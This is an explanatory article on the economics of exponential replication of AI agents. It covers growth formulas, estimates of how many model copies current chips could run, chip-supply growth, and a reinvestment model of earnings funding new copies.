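# Exponential replication of AI agents: how fast an AI population could grow

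## What it means for AI agents to multiply exponentially

Exponential replication of AI agents is compound growth in their number, which happens if the agents already running pay for or build the computers that new ones need. An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Its owner can start a second one in minutes. If each agent earns more than it costs, the profit can buy hardware for another, which can do the same. Estimates of how fast the number could grow range from doubling every year or so to, eventually, doubling every few days.

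*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) counts ordinary deployment as replication, because models whose behavior attracts more hardware become more common, whether or not they aim to reproduce. The growth argument doesn't require a program that secretly copies itself from one machine to another.

### Why computing power is what has to multiply

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. Developers produce this file through training, which is expensive but done only once. Running the finished model, called inference, costs money for as long as the model works. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. Copying the file costs next to nothing. To get twice as much work from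 a finished model, its owner therefore needs twice as many chips to run it but doesn't need to train it again.

A copy is one running instance of a model, able to work independently of the others. Compute is computing power, which analysts count in operations per second or in chips, and it is the thing a copy needs in order to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the relation between them in one line:

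number of copies = A × K / c

K is the compute available for inference, c is the compute that one copy uses, and A is the quality of the algorithms, measured by how much useful work they get from each unit of compute. The formula has no term for the resources used to make a copy. People can run more copies by buying chips, which raises K, or by improving the algorithms, which raises A. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, because of better software, better-suited chips, or both.

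In September 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such motion can develop a singularity in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives said the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars", or hundreds of dollars per agent for about a week of work. OpenAI trained the model once and then paid for the compute to run 10,000 copies of it.

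People do not multiply like this, because each new worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, no matter how skilled the previous one became. A firm that wants 10,000 more engineers this year has to hire them away from other employers. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls this limit the critical brake on physical production so far, because however cheap machines become, "you cannot manufacture new workers".

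One copy of an AI doesn't necessarily do as much work as one person, so the calculations need a common unit. A human-equivalent is the number of copies, or the amount of compute, that does the work of one full-time person. A copy that matched a person's pace and quality and never stopped would work 168 hours a week against a person's 40, which makes it 4.2 human-equivalents. A copy that fails most of its assignments might be worth a tenth of a human-equivalent, or nothing. Copies are also more alike than employees are, which this unit doesn't capture. Lo and Zhao point out that instances of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can take down very many of them at once.

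### Growth rate and doubling time

When growth is continuous, a population that starts at N₀ reaches N₀ × e^(gt) after t years, where e is about 2.718 and g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction of the current population. The doubling time is 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Because growth compounds within the year, a g of 1 multiplies the population by 2.72 in a year rather than 2.

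After ten doublings, a population is 1,024 times its starting size, and after twenty it is a little over a million times its starting size.

| Population multiplies each year by | Growth rate g | Doubling time | Time to grow about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.02 | 35 years | 350 years |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 4.6 | 1.53 | 5.5 months | 4.5 years |
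| 16 | 2.77 | 3 months | 2.5 years |

A yearly gain of 2 percent would be fast for a human population. The threefold row is Epoch AI's estimate of how much the world's stock of AI compute grew in 2025, and the 4.6-fold row is the growth in agent capacity just mentioned. So the hardware that copies run on already doubles in well under a year. That is good evidence of how fast chip factories can currently expand their output. It is weaker evidence for the compounding argument, because people chose and financed that expansion in the expectation of profits that may not arrive. The argument holds only if copies pay for the expansion from their own earnings.

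### Generation time, and growth that speeds up

You can't tell from a doubling time how long one round of copying takes. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time, a term already used in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. For people, it is the average age of a parent when a child is born. For AI agents, it is the time from making one copy to that copy's contribution to the next one. In that time, the copy has to earn the money, somebody has to order the chips, a factory has to make them, and a data centre has to install them. Ord writes about AI systems that design better AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for systems that pay for more systems.

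If one round takes time T and multiplies the population by a factor m, the doubling time is T divided by the base-2 logarithm of m. Ord compares a process that multiplies its input by two every second with one that multiplies it by four every two seconds. Both have a doubling time of one second. The difference between such loops matters in practice when a round takes years. If an investor spends the copies' earnings on a data centre that takes two years to build and quadruples the number of copies, the doubling time is one year, but there are no new copies at the end of the first year.

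A population of AI agents grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its size, so that its doubling time stays fixed. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. Economists often write the general case as dA/dt = k × A^r, where A is the growing quantity and k and r are constants. When r equals 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, A approaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

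Ord shows that this result depends on treating the loop as instantaneous. If growth instead comes in yearly rounds, and each round adds N² copies to a population of N, two copies become 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than three million. The doubling time falls from 7.6 months in the first year to about 1.1 months in the fourth, so growth is superexponential even though the generation time stays at one year. The population is still finite on any date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place.

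A singularity requires the rounds to shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the next takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the process that prints the finest chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while machines remove human delays from the loop, settle into a faster exponential once the loop can shorten no further, and then level off.

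Whether a population of AI agents grows exponentially or faster depends mostly on whether the copies improve as they multiply. If every copy is as good as the last, and costs and earnings per copy hold steady, growth is exponential. Epoch AI has a toy model of what happens if the copies improve. In it, chips do the work of making more chips, and a fixed share of them goes to training, so the total compute spent on training doubles whenever the chip stock does. Better training lets each chip produce more, so the growth rate also rises, roughly doubling with each doubling of the chip stock on Epoch AI's central estimate. The model leads to a singularity, but it leaves out construction time and wear on the chips. By Ord's result, a fixed building delay would turn the singularity into very fast superexponential growth. Epoch AI also accepts that the gains from training must eventually run out,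 because producing a word will always take some minimum number of operations.

In the growth models that the economists Trammell and Korinek survey, fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, is enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research, so that machines can improve themselves, speeds up this transformation but may not cause it alone. The case for much faster growth is therefore stronger when it rests on replication, which doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

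### From von Neumann to the duplicator

The mathematics is older than the computers. John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, published in English a paper that he had first read to a Princeton seminar in 1932. He imagined an economy with a list of goods and a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods and turns out others: steel and machines go in, more machines come out. Doubling the inputs doubles the outputs, and producers reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life. Von Neumann proved that an economy of this kind has a single maximum factor by which all its stocks can expand together in each period, and that this factor depends only on the available processes. It can be smaller than 1, in which case the processes consume more than they make and the economy shrinks. (Economists can now estimate the rate from official statistics on what industries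 buy from each other.)

Von Neumann assumed that labour could expand without limit, which was false in his time. Factories could make more machines but not the people to operate them, so no real economy could grow at his rate for long. Binder argues that AI workers would make the assumption true.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if people could transfer their minds into computers before anyone knew how to build human-level AI. He argued that these minds could replicate quickly and cheaply, that they would do so, and that wages would fall while total wealth rose. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson added machine workers to a simple growth model, where they raise human wages as long as they mainly complement human labour and can lower them once they mainly replace it.

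The best-known popular version of this argument is *The Duplicator*, an essay by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. He borrows a box from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly turns one person into two identical ones. Each copy costs something to make but arrives as an adult with all the original's skills. Karnofsky claims that this alone would make the world economy explode. He says that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. The duplicator would restore it, because more output could again lead to more people, without the long wait for them to grow up. He thinks the economy could then double every year or every month until it ran short of something like atoms or energy.

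Karnofsky's worked example starts with 100 people who make one unit of goods each. Making one duplicate takes ten units, so the first year adds 10 people. The 100 people also have five new ideas, which raise output per person by 5 percent. In the second year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total, enough for eleven or twelve more duplicates. Population growth therefore rises from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. Little seems to happen for a while, and then the figures become too large for Karnofsky's spreadsheet to display. A version in which the population grows only exponentially runs for about a thousand years without reaching that limit.

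The explosive growth in Karnofsky's essay comes from new ideas, which are also the part of his argument most open to doubt. He notes that ideas may become harder to find, and that researchers disagree about whether history shows the accelerating pattern. Without new ideas, his 100 people still grow by 10 percent a year, doubling about every seven years. The growth rate then depends entirely on the price of a copy relative to what the copy produces, and for AI agents that price is mostly hardware.

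### The argument in five premises

Stated for AI agents, the compounding argument needs five things to be true.

1. Copies run on hardware that money can buy. If a useful copy needs far more compute than exists or is for sale, the loop has nowhere to start.

2. Each copy earns more than it costs, counting electricity, the wear on its chips and the hardware itself. This has to hold for the millionth copy as well as the tenth, even though a million copies may be competing for the same customers. Where it fails, the population grows only as long as somebody subsidises it.

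3. The surplus buys more hardware. Copies do not own their earnings; companies, shareholders and governments do, and they may prefer to spend the money on something else. The larger the share that goes back into chips, the faster the growth.

4. Factories can build more hardware quickly. Without this, the copies' earnings bid up the price of the chips that already exist, and the money compounds for a while but the population does not. The physical loop is the slow one. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects growth in robots and factories to start later than growth in AI capability and to proceed more slowly, although it puts the eventual doubling time of physical labour at days or weeks. Binder, who assumes no technology beyond AI that can do human work, gets about a year.

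5. Nature leaves room. Any population has a carrying capacity, the largest number that the available resources can sustain, and a growth curve that looks exponential at the start bends into an S as it approaches that number. For copies the resources are energy, materials and somewhere to put the waste heat. A higher ceiling buys less time than one might expect: at a fixed doubling time, a thousand times more resources allow only ten more doublings.

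## How many copies today's computers could run

The first premise, that useful copies can run on commercially available hardware, can be tested against existing chips. Estimates of the workforce that one company's chips could support range from about a hundred thousand to a few hundred million human-equivalents, mostly because researchers disagree about how much compute a copy needs to do a person's work.

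### From one training run to many copies

A developer that has just finished training a model can use the same machines to run a very large number of copies of it, because training processes trillions of tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. Each training token takes roughly three times as many arithmetic operations as a token the finished model writes, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust every weight. The compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 45 trillion tokens instead. A copy that writes ten words a second without stopping produces about 400 million tokens a year, so the training compute could run about 110,000 copies for a year.

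The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. A bigger model takes more operations per token both in training and in use, so the number of copies depends on how much text the developer trained it on. Developers usually increase size and text together, so each more expensive generation comes with enough compute to run more copies than the last. The calculation is less simple now that developers spend part of their training compute on having models practise solving problems.

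Karnofsky built the best-known version of the argument on this ratio in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the model could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky wrote that this would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population of about five billion. He called this number only a starting point, since the copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware.

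His inputs came from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and he adjusted them for a system that arrives early, around 2036. He assumed that training the system would take about ten times the computing power the report expected anyone to have available by then, and that the computing power needed to run it would be a tenth of the report's central estimate.

No known training run has reached that size. The largest, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky's. At the compute per copy he assumes, that would run about 160,000 copies for a year. If the training run took three months, the same machines could run more than 600,000 copies at once. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson similarly estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing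 about ten words a second, and they expected many millions within a few years (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*). Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 10^30 operations a little under five years after Grok 4, or around 2030.

Karnofsky's method has held up well, although his figure of several hundred million copies does not describe anything that exists. The method was also conservative in one respect, because a company that trains models owns many more chips than one training run uses.

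### Counting in tokens

A newer method starts from the chips that serve a company's customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for this, or 44 percent of its total. The H100 is an Nvidia processor that analysts use as a standard unit for comparing chips. Epoch AI assumed that chips running a model reach only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, which left about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably took between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's traffic of about four billion messages a day, plus use by outside programmers, implied 20 trillion tokens a day, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

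Converting tokens into workers is the harder step, and Epoch AI used two methods. The first assumes that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so the second method used software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

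In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the most recent estimate. They take OpenAI's output to be roughly 10^13 tokens a day and a researcher's daily work to be 5 × 10^5 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

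The estimate of 20 million copies could be off by about ten times in either direction, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

Chan and colleagues say this number applies only once AI systems do research at expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems. The calculation also equates whatever a model writes in up to eight hours with what a researcher achieves in a day, which a sceptic would dispute. OpenAI already uses those tokens, so it would have to stop serving everyone else to run 20 million AI researchers.

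The 20 million are human-equivalents, and the number of copies would be smaller. If each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, about 2.3 million copies running continuously would produce 10^13 tokens a day, and each would do the work of eight or nine researchers.

Some earlier calculations didn't use tokens and instead divided the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute, often 10^15 operations per second. For OpenAI's chips in 2025, that method gives only about 100,000 workers, roughly a seventieth of Epoch AI's median. Nobody knows the brain's compute well, and AI models don't have to work the way brains do, so evidence from models doing actual tasks seems the better guide. That evidence also supports Karnofsky's assumption that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. On Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, that much compute would produce between 8 and 300 tokens a second,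 and a person thinks at about 8 tokens a second.

OpenAI owns a small part of the world's AI chips. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the worldwide total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that roughly half of AI chips run models and half train them. Epoch AI's median estimate implies about 15 human-equivalents per chip, so the 7.5 million chips running models would support about 110 million. Scaling Epoch AI's interval in the same way gives a range of 6 million to nearly 5 billion.

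In a rougher calculation, *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, one chip running all day would do the work of six people, and the world's inference chips would do the work of 45 million. Both calculations use similar token counts and prices, so their agreement adds less support than it would if they were independent.

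### What if each copy has to think for longer?

All of these estimates assume that a copy costs about as much to run as the chatbots and coding agents of 2025 and 2026. That may be too low, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, can use much more computing. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 used roughly $3,000 of computing per task in its most expensive setting. At GPT-5's later price of $10 per million tokens, $3,000 buys 300 million tokens. If human-level AI needed that many tokens to do an hour of a person's work, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would support about 8,000 workers instead of 7 million.

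Karnofsky partly answered this in a footnote. A developer could choose to run fewer copies of a bigger model, but the total output should be at least as high as that of the several hundred million, because otherwise the developer would run the smaller model. This argument works only if copies that use little compute can do human-level work. If a model reaches that level only when it thinks for a very long time, the developer has no such copies to fall back on. Adding more low-compute copies may not help either, since a thousand mediocre attempts at a proof don't necessarily include a good one.

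Price evidence from 2026 suggests that large populations are still possible despite this objection, but would come later. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the task that cost $3,000 in late 2024 would cost about $18 two years later, compared with the $50 to $100 that Epoch AI assumed for an hour of a software engineer's time. The number of workers that the same chips could run would rise from 8,000 back to 7 million in a little over two and a half years. However, these benchmarks may not be typical of other tasks, and the price of a given level of performance falls only after someone has first reached it at a high price.

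Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the list-price value of coding agent use by OpenAI's researchers, who are among the heaviest users, had recently been doubling about every month. They could be running more agents or letting each one think for longer. Only longer thinking would weaken the token method, because it uses more tokens per unit of work.

The Navier–Stokes project gives a rare figure for agents working near the limit of what models can do. Each agent cost hundreds of dollars for about a week, and running one chip for a week costs about $340 at the $2 an hour that 80,000 Hours assumes. So each agent used roughly one chip, or perhaps two or three. At that rate, the world's inference chips in January 2026 could have run a few million such agents at once, well below the 110 million human-equivalents of the previous calculation. But the lower figure counts copies, and it is unclear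 how many people's work each copy did, since they don't sleep and were working on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

For ordinary work, the quality of AI output is more in doubt than its price. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its staff gave six models, including the two strongest on its general index of capabilities, real tasks from their own jobs in November 2026. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The millions of "workers" in these calculations could therefore do only the tasks that models can finish.

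### Digital minds in 2030 and 2050

Chips set an upper limit on the number of copies, but the actual number also depends on demand. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) tries to estimate both. Shiller, of Rethink Priorities, wants to know how many AI systems might come to deserve moral consideration. He defines a digital mind as a system, conscious or not, that shows several of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He counts minds by the roles they fill, so one model that acts as a friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds.

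His demand method considers possible products, from virtual friends and robot pets to AI employees and military drones. For each one, a simulation randomly draws when it first becomes viable, how many customers it could have, how quickly they adopt it and what share of units would count as minds. His supply method multiplies the world's AI compute by the share used for digital minds, then divides by the compute one mind needs.

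| Shiller's estimate | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand method, median | 4.8 million | 1.3 billion |
| Demand method, mean | 265 million | 12 billion |
| Demand method, upper end | 2.3 billion | 91 billion |
| Supply method, lowest combination | about 800 | about 1,000 |
| Supply method, highest combination | 76 billion | 222 trillion |

The supply figures are so far apart because Shiller multiplies three very uncertain numbers. For 2050, his scenarios for total compute differ by a factor of 30,000, from a world in which chip production and design stop improving now to one that spends $5 trillion a year on much better chips. The share that goes to digital minds ranges from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, another factor of 10,000, and he admits that these boundaries aren't "particularly principled". The compute per mind varies by a factor of 700, depending on whether a mind needs as much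 as a human brain or as little as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. Together, these factors produce a range of more than eleven orders of magnitude. The range for 2030 is narrower because the chip scenarios have less time to diverge.

On the demand side, the gap between median and mean comes from products that may never exist. Shiller gives robot pets an even chance of never being developed. AI employees and researchers add little to the median because companies may well use software without stable goals or a personality for that work. In the simulation runs where companies do use digital minds, there can be billions of them, which raises the mean. The upper end is less likely than it looks because Shiller adds up the upper limits for all the products, as if they all succeeded together.

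Shiller's median for 2030, 4.8 million minds, is lower than the 20 million researchers that Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could already support. The two figures are compatible because Shiller leaves out most agents that do economic work without much of a personality. Those agents matter most for the compounding argument, which depends on what copies earn. His finding that compute is unlikely to be the main limit on numbers is more useful for that argument. With middling assumptions, the supply method gives between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of minds active at once in 2030, and most uses would need each mind to be active only occasionally.

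His chip scenarios also look low so far. Even the most optimistic one has the world's AI compute growing about 80-fold between 2025 and 2030, or 2.4-fold a year. It actually grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

### How fast the stock of chips is growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that global AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If the computing power needed to run a copy stays the same, the number of copies the world can run grows at the same rate.

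Newer growth figures are somewhat lower. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. When sales grow this fast, most chips in use are less than a year or so old, so the installed total soon grows at the same rate as sales. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which is a doubling time of just under nine months. The seven-month figure therefore describes the whole period since 2022, including the 2023 surge, and nine months is closer to the current pace.

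The slowdown may not last. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers may be between chip generations, as Nvidia had only recently started shipping its new Rubin chips. Other suppliers are growing quickly. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than a tenth of the computing power the whole world had in January.

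80,000 Hours gives a slower estimate, with total computing power doubling roughly every year. It starts from Nvidia's sales and also finds that chip production, measured in computing power, is growing more than 2.6-fold a year. It then assumes that chips made in the past year supply about half of the total. With steady 2.6-fold growth they would supply more than 60 percent, so the yearly doubling appears to be rounded down.

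If the world's inference chips could support 110 million human-equivalents in January 2026, and the computing power each one needs stays the same, matching the world's five billion working-age people would take about five and a half doublings of computing capacity. At seven to nine months per doubling, that would happen between early 2029 and early 2030. The starting figure is very uncertain, but growth is fast enough that a figure ten times smaller would delay the date by only two to two and a half years. The computing power needed per copy has been falling, which would bring the date forward.

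This calculation estimates capacity, so all the doubts about whether the copies can do the work still apply. It also assumes that the chip industry can keep up the pace for several more years. At the 2026 rate, five and a half doublings would increase the world's total from 15 million H100-equivalents to nearly 700 million.

A single company or site can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. The computing power of the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. One recent record holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If all of it ran models, at 15 human-equivalents per chip, the site could do the work of about 10 million people. Five large technology companies held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63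 percent at the start of 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. A company that starts with a small share can multiply its copies that fast for a while, but its share can't keep rising forever.

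## The reinvestment model: how earnings turn into more copies

Outside money has paid for most of the growth in AI chips so far. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put that year's investment in AI infrastructure at a little over $1 trillion. He expected about $2 trillion the next year, when the leading AI companies would take in only hundreds of billions. Lenders, shareholders and the big technology companies cover the difference. Without them, the number of copies could grow only as fast as the copies' own earnings allowed.

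### The growth formula

Suppose a company runs N copies of a model on hardware it owns. Each copy earns v dollars a year from customers and costs c dollars a year to run, mostly for electricity, cooling and upkeep. The population therefore produces a surplus of (v − c)N dollars a year.

The company puts a share s of this surplus into new hardware. If the hardware for one copy costs k dollars, this pays for s(v − c)N/k new copies each year. The company also loses dN copies a year, where d is the share of hardware that breaks or becomes so inefficient that it earns less than its electricity costs.

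change in N per year = s(v − c)N/k − dN

Dividing by N gives the growth rate:

g = s(v − c)/k − d

The growth rate doesn't depend on N, so a large population grows at the same percentage rate as a small one, and the growth is exponential. The term (v − c)/k is the yearly return on hardware. Its inverse, k/(v − c), is the payback time, or how long a copy takes to earn back the cost of its hardware. If the company reinvests everything and loses a quarter of its hardware each year, the population grows as long as the payback time is under four years.

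Lo and Zhao similarly treat an AI instance as a fixed quantity of compute whose revenue can finance more instances. N cancels only because v, c and k are the same for every copy. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, but v is measured in money, and customers may pay less for the second million copies' work than for the first million's.

Setting s to 1, which means reinvesting the entire surplus, is an extreme assumption. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes an economic model, GATE, in which the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. Real investors hold back because the returns are uncertain and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. However, a company can spend more than its surplus by borrowing, as AI companies are doing now, which works like an s above 1.

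According to Dylan Patel, a megawatt of computing capacity costs Anthropic $10 million to $15 million a year and has brought in as much as $50 million. He says AI companies can now spend this kind of profit on training. Spending on training doesn't add copies directly, so it doesn't count towards s, although a better model may raise v later.

### A worked example

In this example, each copy earns $60,000 a year, roughly a typical full-time salary in the United States. It costs $10,000 a year to run and needs $50,000 of hardware. The company reinvests the whole surplus and loses a quarter of its hardware each year. These are round numbers for illustration. The hardware loss is on the cautious side, since a d of 0.25 means a chip lasts four years on average, whereas Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives six years as a GPU's useful life.

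g = 1 × (60,000 − 10,000)/50,000 − 0.25 = 0.75

The surplus of $50,000 pays for one new copy a year. A quarter of that money only replaces lost hardware, and the other $37,500 adds to the population. The population doubles in 0.69/0.75, or about 0.92 years (11 months), and grows by a factor of 2.1 over a full year.

If the company starts with a million copies, it owns hardware worth $50 billion. The following table shows what happens over ten years if nothing in the formula changes.

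| Year | Copies | Earnings per year | Spending on hardware per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| 2 | 4.5 million | $270 billion | $220 billion |
| 4 | 20 million | $1.2 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 6 | 90 million | $5.4 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| 8 | 400 million | $24 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 10 | 1.8 billion | $108 trillion | $90 trillion |

The growth looks plausible at first because this population grows more slowly than the world's actual stock of AI chips. But by year four, one company spends about as much on hardware as the world spent on AI infrastructure in 2026. By year ten, its copies earn nearly as much as the world economy now produces, and in year eleven they would earn about twice that.

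Earnings on that scale are possible in principle, because the copies' work would add to world output and some of their customers could be other copies. But the world economy would have to roughly double in ten years, mostly because of the copies, or v would have to fall. And k can stay at $50,000 only if factories can increase their yearly output of AI hardware ninetyfold without running short of anything. It's unlikely that both v and k will stay constant for the whole decade.

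The model's assumption about hardware prices is the most likely to fail first, because chip supply takes years to respond to demand. Dylan Patel says that makers of the machines that print the most advanced chips have been slow to raise their production plans, even though AI companies could earn far more from extra chips than the machines cost.

Starting smaller only postpones the problem. A single copy growing at the same rate would take about 18 years to become a million.

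A high enough wage makes the formula fail much sooner. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman considered a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth $100 an hour. At $40,000, it would repay its price in 400 hours, or 17 days. With running costs and wear left out, the formula then gives a doubling time of under 12 days, and no chip factory could deliver that fast. Shulman separates the financial return from the physical one, which depends on how long computers, robots and factories take to produce an equal quantity of themselves. When the financial return is much faster than the physical one, k rises until the payback time is no longer so short.

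### Renting instead of buying

A company can run copies on machines it rents by the hour, with almost no upfront cost. The rent becomes part of c, and the owner of the machines bears the cost of wear.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports what renters were paying for Nvidia's H100 chip in October, which comes to about $24,000 a year. The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53 an hour. If the copy in the example could do its work on one H100, and the rent covered all its running costs, it would have a surplus of $36,000 a year. That is close to the $37,500 the owner had left after replacing lost hardware, but the owner needed $50,000 up front.

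A renter needs only enough cash to last until customers pay. If that is one month's rent, or $2,000, then k is $2,000 and g is 36,000/2,000, or 18 a year. The population would double every two weeks and grow 65-million-fold in a year. Growth would then be limited by how fast the copies can find paying work and how fast their owner can find machines to rent, rather than by money.

Someone still has to buy the machines that the agents rent. A small population can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while by taking over machines that other people were using. If it started with a thousandth of all rentable machines and doubled every two weeks, it would need all of them after 20 weeks. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the stock did.

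Rents would rise long before that. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market price when he wrote. He reasons that companies would bid against each other for the chip until its rent came close to the value of the engineer's work. In the formula, c rises towards v and the surplus shrinks. The profit goes to the chip owners, and the population keeps growing only if they spend it on more chips. The owners' growth follows the same formula, with rent in place of v.

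Rents rose for most of 2026. Asianet Newsable reported in October that rents for Nvidia's H200 chips had gone up 160 percent since January, and rents for H100s 35 percent. Even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent than at the start of the year. This fits Dwarkesh Patel's argument, though an ordinary shortage would also raise rents. Anthropic's revenue per megawatt shows that rents are still well below what the best models can earn.

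Prices for some chips then fell in November. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports Musk's explanation that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large blocks with fast connections. Copies that work independently can use the small blocks, so they wouldn't have to compete with companies that train models for the same machines. Musk was also looking for chips to rent at the time, but only ones that were already running. An AI population that doubles every two weeks would need the same, since machines due next year would be of little use to it.

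Renting also makes it easier to shrink. An owner whose copies stop making a profit still has the hardware and may as well keep running it as long as it earns enough to cover its electricity. A renter can let the lease end, as Anthropic reportedly decided to do with about 50,000 H200s rented from SpaceX.

### An agent that starts with $50

The same arithmetic works on a very small scale. Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent $50 and tells it to take freelance jobs online. It earns $40 for building a web page and spends $30 on computing, which it buys from a model provider as it goes, so it now has $60. The programmer has also told it to start a copy whenever its balance exceeds $150, pass on what it has learned, and give the copy $50.

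The agent owns no hardware, so the $50 of seed money serves as k. A new agent doing one job a day takes 11 days to get past $150, and after that it can fund another copy every five days. The population doubles about every eight days and reaches millions within six months.

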